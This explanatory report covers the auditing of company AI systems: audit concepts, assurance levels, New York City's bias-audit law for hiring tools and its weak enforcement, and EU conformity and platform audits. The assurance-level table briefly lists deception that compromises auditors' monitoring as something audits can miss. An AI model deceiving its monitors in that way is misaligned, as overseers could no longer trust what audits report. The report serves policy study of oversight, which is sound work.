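# Auditing company AI systems: what regulators require, what audits can verify and how firms respond

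## What an AI audit is

An AI audit is a check of an AI system, of how a company builds and runs it, or of a claim the company has made about it. Someone who isn't responsible for the system carries out the check, judges the evidence against a stated criterion and reports a conclusion. Companies use AI systems to screen job applicants, decide on loans, choose what people see online and answer questions, and the people affected can rarely see how these systems work. An audit gives them, or a regulator acting for them, a source of information besides the company.

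AI auditing draws on two older practices. One is accountancy, where an outside professional examines a company's books and gives an opinion on them. The other is the "audit study" of the social sciences. Mökander's *Auditing of AI* (2024), following Gaddis, defines this as a field experiment in which a researcher randomizes some characteristic of individuals and sends them out to test its effect. For example, two testers with matching incomes and references, one Black and one white, might ask the same landlord about the same flat. Social scientists have used such studies since the 1950s, often to detect racial and gender discrimination. The first papers applying the method to software appeared around 2013, according to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023). In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021), Vecchione, Levy and Barocas draw a warning from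 the history of the field experiments. Scholars of those experiments found that the tests had drifted away from the communities that suffer discrimination, and so from their original purpose.

Legislators then began to require audits. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to have an independent audit at least once a year, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must conduct it. Other laws and bills cover hiring tools and the developers of the most capable models. Some AI audits resemble field experiments, in which a landlord does not know that anyone is testing him, while others resemble financial audits, in which an accountant works under contract with access to the books. This probably explains much of the confusion over the word "audit".

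### The parts of an audit and the parties to it

An audit has an object, a criterion, evidence and a conclusion. The object is whatever the auditor examines, within stated limits, for example one version of a hiring tool as one employer used it between January and June. The criterion is the rule, standard or promise against which the auditor judges the object. General guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), allows a wide choice of criteria, including laws, contracts, industry standards and the company's own policies. Evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criterion and that the auditor can verify. The auditor compares the evidence with the criterion to produce findings, then weighs all the findings to reach a conclusion.

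*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes the typical steps of an audit. The company submits documents meant to show that it meets each criterion. The auditor reads them, asks for more or interviews staff, and forms a first opinion. The auditor then checks whether the evidence is true, for instance by having the company show the computation behind its bias tests. Finally, the auditor publishes a report with a verdict on each criterion, an overall outcome and a formal opinion.

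The criterion is the part people most often leave out. "The tool selected 50% of the men and 40% of the women" is a measurement. It becomes an audit finding only when a rule sets how large a difference is acceptable.

The company under audit is the auditee. A legislature, a standards body such as ISO, or the auditee itself may write the criterion. The auditee does so when the auditor holds a company to its own policy. A regulator may order the audit, read the report and punish the failures in it. These roles can overlap. Under the EU platform rules, for example, auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform already uses to monitor its own compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI developers, argues that auditors should judge a company against relevant standards as well as check its own claims. Confirming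 a company's claims establishes very little if the company claims only that it thought about safety before a release.

### Evaluations, reviews, inspections and certificates

An evaluation measures what a model does or can do. A laboratory that puts 500 chemistry questions to a chatbot and counts the right answers has evaluated it. An auditor may use the score as evidence, but the score is not a verdict, and anyone can produce it, including the developer. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) uses aerospace as its standard of comparison. Aerospace certification audits use independent external auditors, follow a traceable process under a recognized standard, and test at the level of the requirement, so a rule about how the parts of an aircraft work together requires a test of the parts working together. Much of what is called AI auditing lacks that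 independence, and often no audit has been done. Of the 58 documents the paper reviews on audits that look beyond a single model, nearly two-thirds propose or sketch an approach instead of applying an existing one.

An internal review is a company's check on its own work. It isn't independent if the team that built the system carries it out. The case is less clear when a separate department does the review, but *AI auditing* (2024) counts it as an audit if the reviewers are adequately separate from the builders. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that the public and other external parties do not see internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely disclose the results.

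A regulator's inspection may use the same methods as an audit, but regulators can legally compel answers and impose penalties, while a private auditor can only report its findings. The European Commission accordingly describes independent audits as one of several sources of information for its supervisors.

A certificate is a document stating that the object met the criterion. It may follow an audit or a conformity assessment, the procedure by which a company shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it. The certificate leaves out the evidence and reasoning, and it can remain in force after the facts have changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want certificates to lapse automatically when the underlying assumptions no longer hold.

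### First, second and third parties

ISO classifies audits by who conducts them. An organization conducts a first-party audit on itself or has someone conduct it on its behalf. A customer or another party with an interest in the organization conducts a second-party audit, as when a city examines facial-recognition software before buying it. An independent body, such as a certification firm or public authority, conducts a third-party audit. This auditor belongs to neither the audited company nor its customers, but the company may well pay it.

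Not everyone uses these terms this way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the company has not hired. This includes journalists and non-profits but excludes paid professionals, whom it calls "external". *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses "third-party" in nearly the opposite way, for an auditor engaged specifically for the job, and says that the work of journalists and academics, however valuable, is not conventionally considered an audit. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) classifies a check by another team in the same organization as "second-party". Readers therefore can't learn much from the label on a report unless they also know who hired the auditor and what the auditor was able to see.

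### Models, weights and access

In machine learning, a model is software that uses arithmetic to turn an input into an output. A credit model, for example, takes an applicant's income and debts and estimates the chance of default. During training, a computer runs through many examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the outputs fit the examples well. A simple credit model may have a few dozen weights, but the language model behind a chatbot has billions, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them.

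Many models produce only a score, which is turned into a decision by a cut-off called the decision threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a bank accepts an applicant whose estimated chance of default is 8% and refuses one at 12%. The bank can change the threshold without retraining the model. Products also combine the model with other software, such as filters, hidden instructions and a user interface, and engineers call the whole combination a system.

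With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and see only its outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. Grey-box access is between the two, and an auditor who has it might see samples of internal logs, or the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but not the weights. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches black-box access to outside researchers and users, grey-box access to trusted third-party auditors, and white-box access to the company's own teams, so the people who usually have the most access are generally the least independent.

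### Outcomes, processes and claims

An auditor can examine a model's outcomes, meaning whom it selects, how often it is wrong and for which groups. The evidence is a record of inputs and outputs, so black-box access may be enough. An auditor can also examine the company's processes, meaning how staff choose training data, what tests they run before a release and who has the authority to stop one. Most of that evidence comes from documents and interviews. Finally, an auditor can check whether a company's claim is true, for example that it tests every new model for its usefulness to weapon-makers.

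A good audit result for one object does not guarantee a good result for another. A bank with exemplary paperwork can run a discriminatory model, and a developer can truthfully claim to have run a test that was worthless. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole company by one part of it an "abstraction error". For example, confirming that a chatbot refuses requests for help with cyberattacks does not establish whether thieves could copy the model's weights or whether staff use an internal version with the refusals removed.

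### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion is meant to give its reader. Accountants use terms set by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), written about checks on sustainability reports, explains two levels. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the information complies, in all material respects, with the criteria. Limited assurance is substantially lower, and the auditor states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the information does not comply. How much confidence this negative conclusion justifies depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked. Even with reasonable assurance, the risk of a wrong conclusion never falls to zero, according to *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from the Institute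 of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW).

The EU platform rules demand reasonable assurance and break the auditor's risk of error into parts. Inherent risk is the chance that a service breaks the rule because of what it is and how people use it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to catch a misstatement. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Accounting textbooks often write the relation as a product:

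audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

If inherent risk is 50% and control risk is 40%, an auditor who wants to be wrong no more than 5% of the time must keep detection risk at or below 25%, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. Auditors seldom have such exact figures, but the formula shows why weak controls at the audited company mean more work for the auditor, who can reduce only detection risk.

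Accountants usually reserve the word "audit" for work that gives reasonable assurance on financial statements, and call work that gives limited assurance a "review". Writers on AI use "audit" more loosely. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and acknowledge that work at the lowest level would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards. They equate accountants' reasonable assurance with their second level. In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at the first level and judged the third and fourth not yet feasible.

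| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to draw out | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, decision records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
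| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

### A credit model and a chatbot

When a bank uses a model to decide on loans, an audit of outcomes examines the model together with its threshold, as applied to every application in a given year. The evidence is the bank's decision records. For criteria, Vadlamani and colleagues note that financial law has its own specifications and that regulators have put some notions of fairness into numbers. One is the four-fifths rule from American employment law, which a bank could adopt as internal policy. The rule divides each group's selection rate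 by that of the most-selected group, and the result, called the impact ratio, should be at least 0.8. If the bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 450 of 1,000 from another, the ratio is 0.75 and the bank fails. If a looser threshold raised those approvals to 700 and 570, the ratio would be 0.81 and the bank would pass, even though the model's weights had not changed.

The choice of criterion can still determine an audit's result. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, meaning that it more often wrongly flagged those who did not go on to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, so that a given score went with the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and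 colleagues use a fairness-auditing tool to show that both claims hold, each under its own definition of fairness. A bank's auditor could face the same conflict, and nobody ever learns whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid. But once a law or policy sets the definition, the auditor can complete the audit, and anyone who objects to the result can raise it with whoever wrote the rule.

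It is hard to decide what an audit of a chatbot should examine. It might examine the model's weights, the finished product with its filters, or the developer's whole operation. The underlying model is general-purpose, which under the EU's AI Act means, in part, that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build it into their own products. A teacher planning lessons and a programmer fixing code use it so differently that its average performance across all uses may not describe how well it works for either of them.

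An audit also needs a criterion. People want to know whether the chatbot is safe, but there is no agreed definition of "safe" for an auditor to apply. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much AI safety research assumes people know unsafe behaviour when they see it. Two auditors relying on that assumption may reach different conclusions. An accountant could not accept an engagement on that basis, because the IAASB makes suitable criteria a precondition for any assurance work. Those criteria must produce information that is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

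Auditors of chatbots therefore work with substitutes. They can check whether a developer follows its own published policy, although this lets the developer set the standard. They can also test a narrow proposition, such as whether three weeks of black-box probing turned up any sign that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A clean result gives limited assurance about one danger. Vadlamani and colleagues would instead define safety one domain at a time, following fields such as financial and environmental law, which wrote specifications for particular uses. This would make auditing a chatbot that gives loan advice much more like auditing the bank's credit model. It would help less with uses that nobody has listed, and a general-purpose model will always have some.

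## Auditing outcomes: bias audits of hiring tools

Hiring tools are much easier to audit than chatbots. A tool that screens job applicants has one task, its output sorts people into those who advance and those who don't, and American regulators have long had a numerical rule of thumb for discrimination in hiring. In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021). An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer has published a summary of the results. Researchers, and later the state's auditors, found few published audits and very little enforcement.

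### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output" about a person, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. It applies only when the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The law exempts junk-mail filters, calculators and spreadsheets.

Whether the law applies depends largely on the words "substantially assist". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits them to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human's judgement. The law therefore does not cover an employer who gives the score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight.

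The law covers screening at any stage, even if a person makes the final choice. But the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), exempts software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The job must be located at a New York City office at least part of the time or, if fully remote, be associated with one. The law also applies to employment agencies located in the city.

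The duty falls on the employer or employment agency, not the vendor that built the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that a city has power over employers in its jurisdiction but not over software companies based elsewhere. As a result, neither the employer nor the auditor it hires can usually see the vendor's model or training data, but they can still count the candidates who passed the screening.

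### Who may audit, and what the auditor calculates

Anyone capable of objective judgement can be an auditor unless they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The department does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. A vendor may commission an independent audit of its own product and offer the results to its customers.

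For a tool that selects people, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number of candidates who advance divided by the number who applied. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get each group's impact ratio.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 80 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Researchers on algorithmic fairness often use the difference between the rates instead, called the demographic parity gap, which here is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Local Law 144 requires the ratio, not the gap, and the two can give quite different impressions of the same tool.

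| Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 200 | 8 of 200 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 180 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

The most selective tool's ratio of 0.80 comes from a difference of two people. The least selective tool rejects 40 women and only 20 men, yet its ratio is 0.89, well above 0.80.

Under the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The ratio for women in the first row is exactly 0.8, and if the tool had advanced one fewer of them, it would have been 0.79. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

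The auditor makes the calculation by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women or Hispanic men. The combinations can show differences that don't appear in the broader groups. In a made-up audit of 2,571 applicants in the department's rule, women have a ratio of 0.979 and no racial group is below 0.84, but Black men have a ratio of 0.806 and Native American women have one of 0.789, the only ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor could have left this ratio out, because the rule allows that for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, partly because such small samples are unreliable. The summary must then justify the omission and still give the group's numbers.

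Many tools score each candidate and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This "scoring rate" replaces the selection rate in the impact ratio. Few employers interview half of their applicants, however. Suppose half of 200 men and half of 200 women score above the median. The audit the law requires would report a perfect impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 30 of them are men, the selection rates are 0.15 for men and 0.05 for women, and the ratio is 0.33.

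### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit, or a clearly labelled link to one, on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. It also states how many people of unknown sex or race the tool assessed. The employer must keep it posted for at least six months after last using the tool. The city has no central collection of these summaries.

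Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice lists the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess and explains how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but this law does not require the employer to provide an alternative. Employers can meet the notice requirement by posting a general notice on their website, which a candidate may never see.

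A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify a candidate. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They point out that a discrimination lawsuit can cost a company far more, and an audit with unfavorable results could help a plaintiff win one.

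### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio is based on who advanced, not on who could have done the job, so it does not measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually get an excellent ratio in a large sample. Federal civil rights law has a different test. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, describes its central question as whether a screening device measures what the job requires. She warns that the Trump administration is attacking the disparate-impact provisions that support this test. Those provisions let workers challenge a practice for its unequal results, and they are a large part of why employers worry about a ratio below 0.8.

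Auditors may test for bias by age, disability or pregnancy, but the law requires them to test only for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The required calculations could therefore fail to reveal that a video-interview tool gives low scores to people with speech impairments.

The data may also come mostly from other companies. An audit normally uses historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, and auditors may pool records from many employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The other employers need not have been hiring for the same kind of job. If an employer contributes 200 applicants to a pool of 50,000, they make up 0.4% of the data, and the employer could be rejecting nearly all of its Black applicants without visibly changing the published ratio. If there are too few historical records for a statistically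 significant audit, the auditor may use "test data" instead. The department has not defined statistical significance or set any requirements for test data, except that the summary must explain where the data came from.

Finally, the law sets no pass mark. The department tells employers that the law "does not require any specific actions" after a bad result. One of its examples of a proper audit, for a tool that scores "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. To judge results, readers tend to borrow the four-fifths rule.

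### Missing audits and employers' discretion

Wright and colleagues tested the law by looking for its results as a job seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, along with leading internship providers, so it represents professional jobs better than shop or warehouse work. The researchers then checked all the students' findings and invited the employers to correct mistakes.

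| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in New York City | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students often used up their 30 minutes without finding anything, and on average clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. They may have missed some notices because employers can send these by post or email, and the students did not submit applications.

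About 95% of these employers had no audit that could be found, but that doesn't prove they broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use an automated tool, or may use one that it believes the law doesn't cover. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where it is hard to find. It may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". They could count employers who appeared to comply, but couldn't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covered. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but only 9% if 200 did.

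The three situations in the department's rule make this problem worse because they depend on how the employer uses the tool, not on the tool itself. Suppose two companies buy the same résumé scorer. One interviews whoever scores highest, so it needs an audit. The other has a written policy that recruiters give the score no more weight than their own reading of the résumé, and if they follow it, the company doesn't need an audit. If they are busy and simply follow the scores, the company is violating the law, but only people inside it can see that. The employer is the first to decide whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

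Employers' replies suggest that many use this discretion. When the researchers wrote to the companies, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied audits that the students had missed. Some of the 23 may well have been right, and 26 self-selected replies are weak evidence about other employers. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

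Some employers avoid the law by giving up the tools, which is legal. One respondent told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had avoided them altogether, even without enforcement. It is unclear whether this helps applicants, since nobody audits the human recruiters who take over.

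There is better evidence that some employers withhold bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city. The researchers acknowledge that none of this proves employers selectively publish favorable audits, but it is what one would expect if they did.

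### The audits that employers posted

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organizations, including some vendors. The reports covered 116 audits, each of a particular tool and position. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report. By an industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

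Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This seems worse than the earlier results, but the two contradict each other less than they appear to, because the 53% is a share of audits rather than ratios. An audit laid out like the department's first example contains 23 ratios, and it counts toward the 53% if any one of them is low. The sample was also larger and later. Most of the individual ratios in it were still above 0.8, and none of the low ones came from a comparison by sex alone.

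Missing information was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Employers can't fill the gap with guesses, because the department forbids auditors to use software that infers people's demographics. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the range of selection rates a group might have if all of the unknown applicants belonged to it:

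selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

In the earlier example, the tool advanced 80 of 200 women. The pool could also include 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 80 ÷ 250 = 0.32. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 130 ÷ 250 = 0.52. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.04, whereas the published ratio would be 0.8.

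Applied to the real audits, this method gave a possible ratio below 0.8 for 70% of the figures. That is close to a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues say the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even the lower figure means that many ratios that look reassuring might fall below 0.8 if the data were complete.

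Some of the data had little connection with real applicants. Test data appeared in 16% of the reports, and the researchers could not identify the type of data in another 9%. One audit used a random number generator to produce the scores of imaginary applicants. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. An audit like that will show hardly any bias whatever the tool does. It may well be legal, because the department set no requirements for test data.

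Pooled data made the remaining audits hard to interpret. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analysis. The rules allow employers to share data, so this is not necessarily improper, but readers usually could not tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer's own hiring. For 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job the tool was screening for.

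In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Auditors evidently disagreed about which groups to consider when identifying that rate. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, even though an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year. Some employers overwrote the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One auditor's reports said whether a tool had "passed" each of its standards, but the researchers found no published report in which that auditor had reported a failure.

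### Enforcement

The department relied on complaints and received few. That low number is poor evidence of compliance, because the department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the City Council that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and would continue with an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

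The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". The state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

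The state auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had taken these companies, all with published audits, from the research at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and had found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. These are not legal findings, and one company may account for several. Still, these were the easiest cases to check, because all 32 companies had published something. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

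In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, stronger reviews of bias audits and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. Those refusals matter more than most of the promises, because an employer that wrongly decides it is out of scope publishes nothing for the department to review and gives its applicants nothing on which to base a complaint. The Comptroller believed that the law already allows the department to look for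 such employers itself.

Timko and Schmidt expect more consistent enforcement if the department keeps its promises. Their firm sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DLA Piper, which advises employers, expects more investigations and higher penalties. Both firms stand to gain business if employers believe these predictions.

The department became stronger in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division gives it more capacity for data-driven investigations. Levine's early priorities have included algorithmic decision-making,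 pricing, subscriptions and worker protections. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. With more staff and its power to issue subpoenas, the department could now ask employers that have posted no audit which tools they use and how much weight their recruiters give the scores.

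## Auditing processes: product rules, online platforms and banks

New York's bias audits measure a hiring tool's outcomes for applicants. Other regulators focus more on how a company manages its systems, because a product not yet on the market has no record of outcomes and because for many harms, such as damage to elections, there is no agreed measure like the impact ratio. But a process audit is a good guide to the system only if companies with sound processes usually produce sound systems. EU product law, EU platform law and American bank supervision all rely on that assumption to some extent, and the published platform audits offer a chance to test it.

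### The AI Act's assessment before sale

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as products. A provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must complete a conformity assessment before selling a "high-risk" system. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, education, credit scoring, biometrics, policing or migration, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or lift. General-purpose models have a voluntary code of practice and separate rules, which the Commission's AI Office enforces.

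No provider has to complete this assessment yet, so nobody can say how well it works in practice. Most of the high-risk duties would have applied from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them after work on technical standards and national assessment arrangements fell behind. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an alert from the law firm White & Case.

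Under the AI Act, a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk, even though its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The provider must write down its reasoning before the sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning, and the database gives them a starting point for finding wrongly exempted systems. New York employers make a similar decision about their hiring tools, but in private.

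The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of the training data and build the system so that it keeps logs. It must also write instructions for customers and make human oversight possible. Verma and colleagues set out these duties article by article. The technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years, describes the design, the data and the test results, so the assessment covers some outcomes as well as the process. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure, so the provider chooses a measure and a level and must justify them.

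Verma and colleagues also write that notified bodies, which are independent organizations that EU countries have approved to assess products, evaluate high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. This overstates their role, because the Act lets providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
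| Hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality-management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. This isn't an audit, because the provider judges its own compliance. National authorities can investigate later, but customers may already be using the system by then.

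A notified body reviews the quality-management system and the documentation, can examine the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. If nothing else settles the matter, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its weights, a right New York's auditors don't have. The provider needs a new assessment after any substantial change to the system.

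Approved bodies may be scarce at first, so the 2026 amendments let bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the high-risk AI in those products before they are approved under the AI Act. This arrangement lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026. The amendments also clarify that a product containing high-risk AI does not automatically need a notified body. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the law on that product allows it.

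Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards organizations write at the Commission's request. For example, the Act requires good data governance, and a standard can specify which checks on a dataset are enough. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may ignore the standard but must then demonstrate compliance another way. Standards committees, rather than legislators, will therefore set much of what auditors check. For biometric systems, the standards also affect whether anyone outside the company assesses the product, because a provider can't avoid review by a notified body by applying standards that don't exist yet.

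### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can already buy certification of how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, describes how to run an "AI management system", meaning an organization's policies, responsibilities and routines for managing AI. The organization sets objectives for its use of AI, assesses the risks and the effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what went wrong. A certification firm reads the organization's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the written policies. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

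Such a certificate shows that the part of the organization it names had these routines and appeared to follow them when the auditors looked, but not that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe, because the standard sets no performance level for models. Suppose a vendor's policy is to test its hiring tool every quarter and investigate any impact ratio below 0.6. The auditors find four properly recorded tests with ratios of about 0.65. The vendor has followed its policy and could well keep its certificate, although the tool failed the four-fifths rule in all four tests.

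A certificate may also cover only a single product or office, so a customer who sees the logo on a vendor's website should ask which products the certificate covers and what the vendor's own limits are. The certificate creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because only harmonised standards do that.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Under the amended AI Act, AI built into the largest online platforms, such as a chatbot inside a very large search engine, will follow a different route. The "first point of entry" for assessing it is the risk assessment and audit that the Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Platforms have published two full rounds of these audits, so there is much more evidence about them than about conformity assessments.

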